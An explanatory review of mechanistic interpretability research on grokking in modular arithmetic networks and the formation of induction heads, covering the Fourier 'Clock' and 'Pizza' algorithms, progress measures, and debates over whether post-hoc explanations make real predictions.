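# Mechanistic explanations of grokking and induction heads: what they explain and what they predict

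## What are grokking and induction heads, and what would count as predicting them?

Grokking and the formation of induction heads are abrupt changes that can occur while a neural network is trained. In grokking, a small network memorises its training examples and, much later, begins to correctly answer questions it has never seen. Induction heads are components of language models that copy earlier patterns in a text. They form within a short period early in training, just as the model becomes much better at using earlier text. Researchers have described the mechanisms behind both changes in unusual detail, so both are common worked examples in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain a network's behaviour by the parts that produce it.

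Safety is another reason for the interest. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that if a capability can appear after only a little more training, tests on a half-trained model give limited assurance about the finished one.

### Training, test data and weight decay

A neural network is a long formula full of adjustable numbers, called weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into training one: an architecture (the shape of the formula), data, a task and a learning rule. The task supplies a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. The learning rule works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little that way:

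$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. Training repeats this update thousands or millions of times, and anyone running it can record every weight at every step. According to Simon and colleagues, the outcome is hard to predict because the process is complex, with so many interacting parts.

A low loss on the training data may mean only that the network has memorised it. Researchers therefore measure the test loss, which is the loss on examples never used to adjust the weights. They also report accuracy, the share of questions on which the right answer gets the highest probability. Accuracy is the cruder measure, because the probability of the right answer can rise for a long time without becoming the highest, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

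Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, so a weight stays large only if the loss gradient keeps pushing it away from zero. This usually discourages memorising, which tends to need many large weights.

### Grokking as first observed

The classic tasks are arithmetic problems in which the numbers wrap around. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a clock, where five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. This is addition modulo 12.

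Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They took complete tables of an operation, replaced each number with an arbitrary symbol, and trained a small transformer on some of the cells. The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, had two layers and roughly 400,000 weights. It had to fill in the remaining cells, much like a Sudoku. Their most dramatic run used division modulo 97, with half the table for training. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. After 100,000 steps, the network could still fill in almost none of the other half correctly, and test accuracy came close to perfect only near the millionth step.

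Addition on a 12-hour clock shows what changes during grokking. Suppose the training data include 8 + 5 = 1 but not 9 + 5. After memorising them, the network gets the first sum right but has about a one-in-twelve chance of getting the second right. After grokking, it also gets the second right, answering 2.

Power and colleagues also found that the delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On one task, a table of ways to combine permutations of five objects, training sets held about 25 to 30 per cent of the cells, and removing a further one per cent of the data raised the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50 per cent. With plenty of data, the delay shrank and the training and test curves moved roughly together. On some tables the network failed to generalise. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it never did so within the steps allowed, even when trained on 95 per cent of the cells.

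Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most of the other adjustments tested. But the famous million-step run used no weight decay, which is hard to reconcile with any explanation that attributes grokking to weight decay alone.

Small changes in training settings can make grokking disappear. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand tiny models on a simpler task, deciding whether the first three digits of a string of 1s and 0s contain an odd number of 1s. With too little weight decay, the models only memorised. With more, they grokked, memorising first and generalising later. With more still, they generalised without memorising first, and with too much they learned nothing.

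It is unclear how far grokking extends beyond toy problems. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, class it as an edge case that is no practical concern in training frontier models. They also cite others' observation that grokking looks dramatic in large part because accuracy is plotted, and that the loss curves are less remarkable. Barez and colleagues similarly say that grokking occurs almost exclusively in closed, well-defined tasks, but add that general-purpose language models have shown something conceptually similar.

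### Attention heads and the jump in in-context learning

Language models instead predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every position in the text, and each layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head scores the relevance of that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into proportions, and brings in information from those positions, mixed in those proportions. Other parts of the layer then work on each position separately.

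A circuit is a part of a network's weights that carries out an identifiable step of its computation, such as a pair of heads that together copy a word. In ablation, researchers remove a component, or replace its output with something uninformative, and run the network again to see whether a behaviour depends on that component.

In-context learning means using earlier text in the prompt to predict later text better, without changing the weights. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) measured it in 34 transformers by comparing the loss on the 50th token of a text with the loss on the 500th. A model that uses the earlier text well should have a lower loss on the 500th.

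Early in training, the gap in loss between positions 50 and 500 was under 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. For the large models, this window came only 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training. The overall loss, which otherwise fell smoothly, showed a small bump at the same place. Models with a single layer had no bump and little in-context learning, however long they trained.

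Induction heads appeared during the same period of training. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. To check that a head does this rather than relying on familiar phrases, Olsson and colleagues tested it on random tokens repeated in the same order. An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer, which records at each token which token came before it.

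Some predictions got worse. Olsson and colleagues followed individual tokens in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The model became much better at finishing "The Dursleys", a phrase that comes up several times. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley" and a mechanism that copies would be expected to repeat it.

### The complaint about explaining things afterwards

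Both explanations started from networks that had already changed. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers until they grokked, then worked out from the final weights that the networks add numbers by treating them as rotations around a circle. They call this style of work "post-hoc".

Nanda and colleagues also defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before an abrupt change in behaviour and are causally linked to it. But calculating either one requires knowing which rotation frequencies the finished network uses, so nobody could have computed them during the original training run. Barez and colleagues describe this as the usual pattern, in which researchers derive the measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). Nanda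 and colleagues say in their conclusion that they have no general way to predict when the abrupt change will happen.

The order was much the same for induction heads. The Anthropic group first found them in small trained models, and only later followed their formation through saved training snapshots. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) still says it is unclear when and why they form in training on natural language.

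*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, raises this as an objection. Its author points out that people saw grokking before they looked inside the networks, and asks whether there are any counterexamples. The essay raises the same objection about induction heads. Ordinary loss measurements and a test of copying random tokens had already revealed the rapid gain, and in the author's view interpretability showed only that the gain coincided with the appearance of the heads.

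The objection applies even if the explanations are true. Someone who knows how a run ended can keep searching the weights until an explanation fits, and in a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, many explanations could fit. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes more generally that several plausible explanations may account for the same behaviour, many of them devised afterwards and never validated in advance. Jeffares and van der Schaar worry about narrow hypotheses tailored to a single curious phenomenon. They want researchers to try to falsify broader theories and to borrow preregistration from other sciences, which means writing down the expected result before running the experiment. Otherwise, an explanation could fit every past case without giving researchers a specific prediction for the next one.

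### What would count as a prediction

Almost everyone in this debate wants predictions, but they disagree about what should be predicted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a mechanistic explanation as one that is, among other things, "predictive on new examples, and testable by interventions". Simon and colleagues want falsifiable, quantitative predictions about the course of training. An explanation could easily meet the first standard and fail the second. For example, it might predict how one network will answer addition problems it hasn't been tested on, but not whether another network will ever learn to add.

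Internal checks are tests that stay within the network under study. A hypothetical example is the prediction that a model will stop completing *The cat* with *sat* if a particular head is removed. These checks usually use ablation. A circuit is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour with the rest of the network disabled. Such checks are real tests because they can fail. But as Barez and colleagues note, ablating a head in a final model shows only that the behaviour depends on the head at that checkpoint, not that the head's formation caused the capability to develop.

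To answer the complaint, a prediction must apply to networks beyond that one or be made before the event happens. The table separates four kinds of prediction, and its examples are all invented.

| Kind | What the researcher commits to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence prediction | The same mechanism will turn up in networks not yet examined | "A network trained on subtraction modulo 59 will use rotations too." |
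| Intervention prediction | A specified change to data, architecture or training will have a specified result | "If we shuffle the words in every training text, induction heads won't form." |
| New-phenomenon prediction | A kind of behaviour nobody has reported will occur under stated conditions | "Alternate between two languages every million steps, and the model will lose its induction heads and regrow them." |
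| Timing forecast | The event will fall within a stated part of a run, before it has happened | "We are at step 10,000; test accuracy will pass 90 per cent between steps 40,000 and 50,000." |

An intervention prediction concerns the effect of a change to training, so testing it requires training a network with that change. It is easy to confuse with ablation, which also involves a change, but to a network that already exists.

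Predictions that a mechanism will recur vary widely in how easily they could be wrong. Predicting that it will reappear when the same network is retrained from different random weights carries little risk. It is riskier to predict that it will appear in another architecture or on another task, provided "the same mechanism" is defined strictly enough to exclude different mechanisms.

A practical problem with all of these is that papers rarely record when an idea arose. "Our theory predicts X, and we observe X" reads the same whether the authors thought of X before or after the experiment. Preregistration would show which came first.

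A formula fitted to finished runs is the result most likely to be mistaken for a timing forecast. For example, a researcher with twenty runs that all grokked might find an equation relating the step at which each run grokked to its weight decay and amount of data. The equation may match all twenty runs closely, but this is in-sample fit, which is agreement between a formula and the same data used to set its constants. Some of that agreement comes simply from having constants to adjust. A straight line has two constants, so it can pass exactly through any two points with different inputs, even if the points are unrelated. A formula with more constants can fit more points.

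The formula also can't predict whether a new run will grok at all if it was fitted only to runs that grokked, and Power and colleagues had tables where grokking never happened. It may use a quantity that is available only at the end of training, or fail when a new run differs in something that all twenty had in common. Setting some runs aside while fitting the constants helps, but less than it seems if the researcher chose the form of the equation after looking at every run.

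Power and colleagues' result about shrinking training sets describes runs that had ended, but it can also be used to forecast a new one. Suppose someone trains a network on 30 per cent of the cells in a new table, and it generalises at step 20,000. If removing each one per cent of the cells lengthens the time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent, removing five per cent multiplies that time by between 5.4 and 7.6. Before starting the next run, the person can write down a timing forecast that the network will generalise between steps 108,000 and 152,000 with 25 per cent of the cells. The forecast may well be wrong, and the run will test it.

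It also involves no circuits. A forecast can succeed just because a pattern in past runs continued, in the way people predicted eclipses long before anyone had a theory of gravity. A successful forecast supports a mechanistic account only if the account contributed to the forecast, so that someone who knew just the old training curves would have predicted something different, or nothing.

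## How does the Fourier account explain grokking in modular addition?

According to the Fourier account, a network learning modular addition slowly builds a circuit that adds numbers by rotating them around a circle. Test accuracy jumps only later, when weight decay has removed most of what the network memorised. The name comes from Fourier analysis, which describes patterns as sums of regular waves. Nanda and colleagues based the account on reverse-engineering one small transformer.

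### The task and the network

Each question has the form "a b =", where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 112. The answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by 113, so 50 + 80 gives 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 questions. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

The transformer has a single layer. An embedding table maps each input number to a list of 128 values. Four attention heads bring information about a and b to the position of the equals sign, where 512 neurons process it. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A last set of weights turns the neurons' outputs into 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The network assigns the highest probability to the answer with the highest logit.

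Training lasted 40,000 epochs, with a weight decay of 1. Each epoch, or pass through the training set, was a single training step because every update used the whole set. Training accuracy soon reached 100 per cent, while test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

### Adding by rotation

If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, they are about 3.19 degrees apart, so 50 is at 159.3 degrees and 80 is at 254.9 degrees. The angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is a full turn plus 54.2 degrees, the position of 17. Dropping the full turn has the same effect as subtracting 113.

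The network represents each number by its position on the circle, which is the cosine and sine of its angle. Two standard identities combine the positions of a and b into the position of their sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Here w = 2πk/113, and the frequency k is how many times the sequence of numbers goes round the circle. For 50 + 80 with k = 1, the first identity gives (−0.935)(−0.261) − (0.354)(−0.965) = 0.586, which is the cosine of 54.2 degrees.

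The embedding is a lookup table that can hold any value for each input, so it can supply the sines and cosines of a and b directly. Multiplying them is harder because most of a network's operations only add their inputs using fixed weights. Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier write-up of the same project, found that the network computes these products partly with its attention heads and partly with the neurons' cut-off at zero.

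The network then scores each candidate answer c:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

This step is also easy, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the last set of weights can store. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

With a single frequency, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than some wrong ones. At k = 1, the correct answer, 17, scores 1, while 16 and 18 each score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. Changing the frequency only changes which wrong answers score almost as high. At k = 14, the answers eight places away score about 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112, which is one less than 113.

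The network therefore adds the scores from several frequencies. Nanda and colleagues' network used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which they call its key frequencies. The table shows the scores for some candidate answers to 50 + 80, assuming all five count equally. The totals come from unrounded values.

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
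| 18 (1 too high) | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 (8 too high) | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 (16 too high) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 1 and 33, each sixteen places from the right answer. The right answer leads them by about 2.4 points, whereas with a single frequency it leads its closest rival by only 0.0015 points. To make an answer a hundred times as probable as its closest rival, a network needs a lead of about 4.6 points. With five frequencies, it can reach that lead by roughly doubling its scores, but with one it would have to multiply them by about 3,000, which takes large weights. Pearce and colleagues found the same method in a network that adds modulo 67. They say the network uses several frequencies because this lets it lower its loss without larger weights, which weight decay penalizes.

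### Evidence from the finished network

Fourier analysis can describe any table of numbers as a sum of waves, so finding waves in a network isn't evidence by itself. Nanda and Lieberum were surprised by how few they needed. Arithmetic modulo 113 allows 56 distinct frequencies, but only six were prominent in the embedding, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five of those.

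Next, Nanda and colleagues looked at the weights that connect the neurons to the logits. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduced these weights with an error of less than 0.55 per cent of their overall size. If the account is correct, the neurons should supply each pattern with a multiple of cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)). For each pattern, a single term of this kind explained between 93.2 and 98.2 per cent of the variance in what the neurons supplied across all the questions.

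They also fitted the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines, one per key frequency, which explained 95 per cent of the variance. The formula has only five adjustable constants to match about 1.4 million logits (113 for each of the 12,769 questions), so such a close fit is very unlikely to come from adjusting the constants alone.

Individual neurons followed the pattern too. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance.

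The last kind of evidence comes from ablations. The loss after an ablation can be compared with 4.73, the loss of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' outputs with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Replace the logits with the five-cosine formula | 0.000000047 |
| Delete everything from the logits except the key frequencies | 0.000000072 |
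| Remove the ten patterns between neurons and logits | 5.27 |

The last row is the most persuasive because, without those ten patterns, the network does worse than if it gave every answer the same probability, so it depends on them. The improvements in the middle rows are tiny in practice, since the intact network already gives the right answer a probability above 99.9999 per cent, but they suggest that the parts the formulas leave out are mostly noise.

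The formulas describe 79 neurons less well, and it is unclear why the embedding contains a sixth frequency. These internal checks also cover only one network, and Pearce and colleagues note that some networks of other designs represent the numbers in a less circular way.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues knew how the finished network works, so they could look for the same circuit in checkpoints saved during training. Their two progress measures apply the ablations to those checkpoints.

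Restricted loss is the loss computed from only a constant and the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) terms of the logits at the key frequencies. It measures how well the rotation circuit would do by itself. Nanda and Lieberum, who called an early version "trig loss", found that it was almost the same on training and test questions, as one would expect if the restriction removes memorised answers.

To measure excluded loss, Nanda and colleagues did the reverse, deleting the key frequencies, keeping everything else and computing the loss on the training questions. Memorised answers follow no regular pattern, so they should be spread thinly over thousands of wave components, and deleting a few of these should barely raise the loss. An excluded loss close to ordinary training loss therefore means the network is relying on memory, while a much higher one means it needs the circuit even for questions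 it had memorised.

The two measures, together with the total size of the weights, divide training into three phases.

During **memorisation** (epochs 0 to 1,400), training loss and excluded loss fall together, while test loss and restricted loss stay high. The network is learning its training examples without using the key frequencies.

During **circuit formation** (epochs 1,400 to 9,400), training loss and test loss are both flat. But excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, as the network gradually switches from memorized answers to the rotation circuit for questions it already answers correctly. The sum of the squared weights also falls. Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay probably drives the change, because the rotation circuit can produce the same answers with smaller weights. In a run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose and the network never grokked.

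During **cleanup** (epochs 9,400 to 14,000), excluded loss levels off while restricted loss keeps falling. Test loss suddenly drops, the sum of squared weights falls steeply, and the remaining weights concentrate in a few frequencies.

Commenting on Nanda and Lieberum's write-up, Daniel Kokotajlo asked why training would strengthen a partly formed circuit that was still too weak to replace memorisation, given that stronger circuits need larger weights. Nanda replied that training was probably shrinking the memorising weights at the same time, but that he hadn't looked deeply enough to be confident.

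### Why test accuracy jumps during cleanup

During circuit formation, the circuit and the memorising weights both contribute to the logits for an unseen question. The circuit favours the right answer, while the memorising weights, which developed to fit other questions, effectively add noise.

Suppose the circuit puts the right answer 4 points ahead of every wrong one, and the memorising weights add a random amount between −10 and +10 to each of the 113 scores. Some wrong answer will usually end up with the highest score. If the noise shrinks to between −2 and +2 while the circuit stays the same, no wrong answer can make up the 4 points, and accuracy is 100 per cent.

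Nanda and colleagues found signs of this in the saved copies. Deleting everything but the key frequencies made half-trained networks more accurate, so they could already generalise better than their test scores suggested. Once the circuit can handle the training questions, the memorised answers do little to lower the loss, and weight decay removes them. Pearce and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their task with strings of 1s and 0s, where most weights moved smoothly from the memorising solution to the general one. The rapid improvement came when weight decay removed the last weights attached to irrelevant digits.

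Cleanup may not explain the whole jump, though. The restricted loss curve bends at about the time grokking begins, which suggests that the circuit was also changing faster. Nanda and Lieberum had originally divided the same run differently, with rapid circuit development from about epoch 8,000 to 12,000 and an overlapping cleanup from 9,000 to 13,000. They proposed that growth accelerates because each part of a circuit becomes more useful as the other parts improve, a hypothesis they called "admittedly post-hoc". In both versions, early progress is broadly followed by cleanup, but how much each contributes to the jump is less certain.

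### Hidden progress in another task

Barak, Edelman and colleagues had already argued in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that flat training curves can hide steady progress. They trained networks to predict whether a few particular bits in a string contain an odd number of 1s, without being given the positions of those bits.

For example, suppose that only four of 51 bits affect the answer. There are 249,900 possible sets of four. A network that has identified three of the right bits still does no better than chance, because the missing bit reverses the answer half the time. Partial success therefore doesn't show up in accuracy, and in most of the networks the error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped rapidly.

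In a million trials, Barak and colleagues saw no runs that succeeded almost immediately. This is evidence against the explanation that training finds the right set by random search, because a few lucky runs should then succeed that early.

Their theory gives a different explanation. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the answer is the product of the four relevant bits. For a simple starting network, the first update to each weight depends on the product of the answer and that weight's bit. If the bit is one of the four, it cancels out and leaves a product of three bits; otherwise, the result is a product of five. The neuron's response is more strongly correlated with products of three bits than with products of five, so the first update is slightly larger for the weights on the relevant bits. Training amplifies this difference long before the answers improve. Barak and colleagues proved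 that a simplified network's error stays at or above 49 per cent for nearly all the time before it succeeds.

They tracked this progress by the largest change in any weight from its starting value. One can calculate this during training without knowing which bits count. They also started from a theory that implied hidden progress, which their measurements then revealed. Nanda and colleagues instead started from a finished circuit and traced how it had formed.

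Both projects provide evidence against the idea that the networks found a general solution by chance. Nanda and Lieberum argue that the steady changes inside their network rule out a random walk, in which training drifts among solutions that fit the training data equally well until it reaches one that generalises.

### Does the jump depend on the metric?

Steady improvement can look like a sudden rise in accuracy because of the way accuracy is scored. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) made this objection about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger language models. Many tests give credit only when every token of an answer is right. If a model gets each of five digits right half the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right about 3 per cent of the time. If it gets each digit right 90 per cent of the time, it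 gets the whole answer right about 59 per cent of the time.

More than 92 per cent of the claimed abilities of this kind in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing metrics. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted wrong tokens in GPT-3 models' arithmetic, performance improved smoothly with model size.

Their paper compares models of different sizes, whereas grokking happens within a single training run. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) applied the objection directly to grokking. They showed that even linear networks performing linear tasks can grok, and that the sharp rise in accuracy may be an artefact of how accuracy is measured rather than a transition from memorising to understanding.

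The objection only partly applies to Nanda and colleagues' network. Its answers are single tokens, so there are no digits to combine, and its test loss also drops suddenly even though loss is a continuous measure. Progress is smoother in restricted and excluded loss, which separate the circuit's effect from that of memorization.

Later work on language models also found jumps that remained under continuous metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), performance on two multiple-choice exams began to improve only after training loss fell below a threshold, whether the researchers measured it with accuracy or continuous scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measurements changed abruptly at the same time. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric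 explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which ones reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

### Why the measures were retrospective

Restricted and excluded loss both depend on the finished network's key frequencies, and these differ from run to run. When Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks, identical except for their random starting points, each learned a different set. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

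In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues give a partial solution, which is to calculate excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and take the highest result. This doesn't require the finished network, and they say the resulting curves are broadly similar. Researchers could have used this version during training, but only if they already knew that networks tend to solve this task with waves, which Nanda and colleagues learned by studying finished networks.

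Even then, the measure wouldn't show when the jump was coming. Nanda and colleagues had no threshold for predicting it. All five runs had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. If excluded loss started rising in a sixth run, a researcher could reasonably suspect that a circuit was forming, but wouldn't know whether to expect grokking at epoch 6,000 or 10,000. Researchers have since developed early-warning measures to try to address this problem.

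Nanda and Lieberum also didn't know why the original network used those particular frequencies, or why it used five or six of them. They reported another phase change around epoch 43,000, but didn't know what algorithm the network used after it.

In a later self-review under the write-up, Nanda says he is proud of the work, mainly because it proved that researchers can reverse-engineer a non-trivial algorithm from a trained network. But he thinks people often overrate it. The techniques are specific to modular addition and not very useful on real models, and he thinks people underestimate how much harder even a one-layer language model is to interpret. He also warns against treating grokking as a key insight into how language models learn, because it is fragile and requires repeating the same data many times. He sees grokking as a hint that individual circuits in language models may form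 suddenly, but says this needs much more evidence from real models.

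## Did the Fourier algorithm turn up in other networks and tasks?

Nanda and colleagues' account implies that if a network adds by rotation because rotation suits the task, other networks trained on that task should do the same. Researchers have since looked for the algorithm in other architectures, other kinds of arithmetic and pretrained language models. They have repeatedly found waves and circles, but it is much less clear whether the networks use them in the same way.

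### The Clock and the Pizza

The first complication came from modular addition itself, when Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested in *The Clock and the Pizza* whether networks reliably rediscover known algorithms, as several earlier studies had suggested. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, like Nanda and colleagues' network. In the other, they fixed the attention so that each head simply added together what it took from the two inputs. Both networks reached 100 per cent accuracy and placed the numbers on circles, but only the one with ordinary attention seemed to add by rotation. Zhong and colleagues call that method the Clock and the other network's method the Pizza.

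The Pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 5 and 8 lies in the direction of 6.5. Doubling 6.5 gives 13, which is 1 o'clock, the correct sum. The numbers 3 and 10 also add up to 13. Their midpoint lies on the opposite side, in the direction of 0.5, and doubling that also gives 1. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, contains the midpoint.

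A standard identity shows why this works:

$$\cos(wa) + \cos(wb) = 2\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The sines follow the same pattern, so the midpoint sits at half the angle of the sum. To double the angle, the network can use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. Neurons that cut off at zero can easily compute absolute values, because one neuron can handle x and another −x. The Clock has to multiply values from a by values from b, which is harder without attention.

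The two methods give each candidate answer c a different score:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is 1 when a and b are equal and close to zero when they are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 8 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 3 and 9, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 10 and 12. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that some can distinguish pairs that others cannot. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network, it was right 32.8 per cent of the time, compared with 91.4 per cent when they kept three. The other network was always right with three.

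They used this difference to build a test, "distance irrelevance", whose score is low if the right answer's logit depends heavily on a − b, as it should in a Pizza network. The score was 0.17 in the fixed-attention network and 0.85 in the other. Their second test, "gradient symmetricity", compares the effects of slightly changing the embeddings of a and b. These effects should be alike if the network uses the midpoint of the two embeddings. The score was 99 per cent in the fixed-attention network and 33 per cent in the other.

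The Pizza formula also explained over 99 per cent of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits, measured one circle at a time. The Clock formula explained about 75 per cent, which a researcher might have accepted as a decent fit without the Pizza formula for comparison.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. As attention increased, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at higher attention strengths. But these results cover only networks with circular embeddings, which were 34 per cent of the one-layer runs and between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones. The criterion for circularity was strict, so some of the other networks may have had roughly circular embeddings. In others, the numbers lay along lines or complicated curves that Zhong and colleagues did not explain. *Beyond Neural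 Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes circular structure as a robust regularity of modular addition, and lists Zhong and colleagues' paper among its evidence.

### Is there one algorithm underneath?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

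A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, so the networks can only approximate this. Each wave groups numbers that are neighbours on its circle. For example, at frequency 14 in Nanda and colleagues' network, the neighbours of 17 are 9 and 25. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. A neuron responds to a group that contains the right answer. Other frequencies group the numbers differently, and the right answer is the number that all the groups share.

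Unlike the separate accounts, the unified one predicts how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus. If a network needs only enough frequencies to rule out the wrong answers, that number should grow with the logarithm of the modulus, so making the modulus ten times larger should add a fixed number of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and attention-free networks on prime and composite moduli of very different sizes, and logarithmic curves closely fit the frequency counts.

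This result is real but limited. McCracken and colleagues fitted the curves' constants to the same counts, and the theorem behind the prediction shows only that this many randomly chosen frequencies would be enough, not that training will stop there. For modulus 113, Nanda and colleagues' network uses five frequencies. If those five count equally, McCracken and colleagues' inequality requires 11 to guarantee a 50% chance of the same lead over wrong answers. Some networks use every available frequency. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding cuts this to a few, and McCracken and colleagues, who found this, don't know why.

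They report that they first expected networks to use the exact theorem when the modulus was composite, and early results seemed to support this. Then they noticed that the networks also used frequencies that didn't divide the modulus, with neurons that looked much the same, so they widened the theory to include these. The preference for exact divisors that they report for modulus 66 is therefore partly something they built the theory around. Their conjecture that networks will use exact or approximate cosets on every other group is riskier, and they left it for others to test.

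In a follow-up by much the same team, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded Zhong and colleagues' own networks and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. In the supposed Clock network, two coordinates explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in the neurons' inputs and traced out the same disc of midpoints as in the Pizza network. The team concludes that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

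Results in their own appendix make that hard to accept without qualification. When they trained new networks and repeated Zhong and colleagues' tests, gradient symmetricity still separated the two kinds of network strongly, although neither test sorted every network correctly. They also found that some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks contained a term in a + b, which suggests that attention was doing a little of the multiplication. Most likely, both kinds of network start from nearly the same midpoints but process them somewhat differently. Whether this counts as one algorithm or two depends on how detailed a definition of "algorithm" is used.

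### Three explanations of the same permutation networks

The numbers in modular addition form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members and a way to undo each one. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects also form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. The order usually matters, so combining rearrangements can't be represented as moving around a single circle, as modular addition can.

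Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the Fourier account to all finite groups. They used representations, which assign a matrix (a square grid of numbers) to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, with one representation for each frequency. In their algorithm, a network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes a candidate c, and adds up the diagonal entries. The total is highest when c is right, because the third matrix then exactly undoes the product of the first two.

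Chughtai and colleagues trace the project to a party conversation in which two colleagues noticed the connection with representation theory, so the idea may well have come before most of the evidence. They studied one permutation network closely, then trained networks of two architectures on seven groups. By their measures, all of the networks used the algorithm. In the main network, deleting the product of the matrices for one key representation raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 expected from guessing uniformly among the 120 answers.

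They also expected networks to learn mainly simple representations, with small matrices, and to show no consistent preference between two that used four-by-four matrices. But over 50 runs, the networks often learned representations with larger matrices, and they learned one of the two four-by-four representations clearly more often than the other. The number of representations also varied from run to run. Chughtai and colleagues call this "weak" universality, meaning that networks share a general method but differ in the particular circuits they learn.

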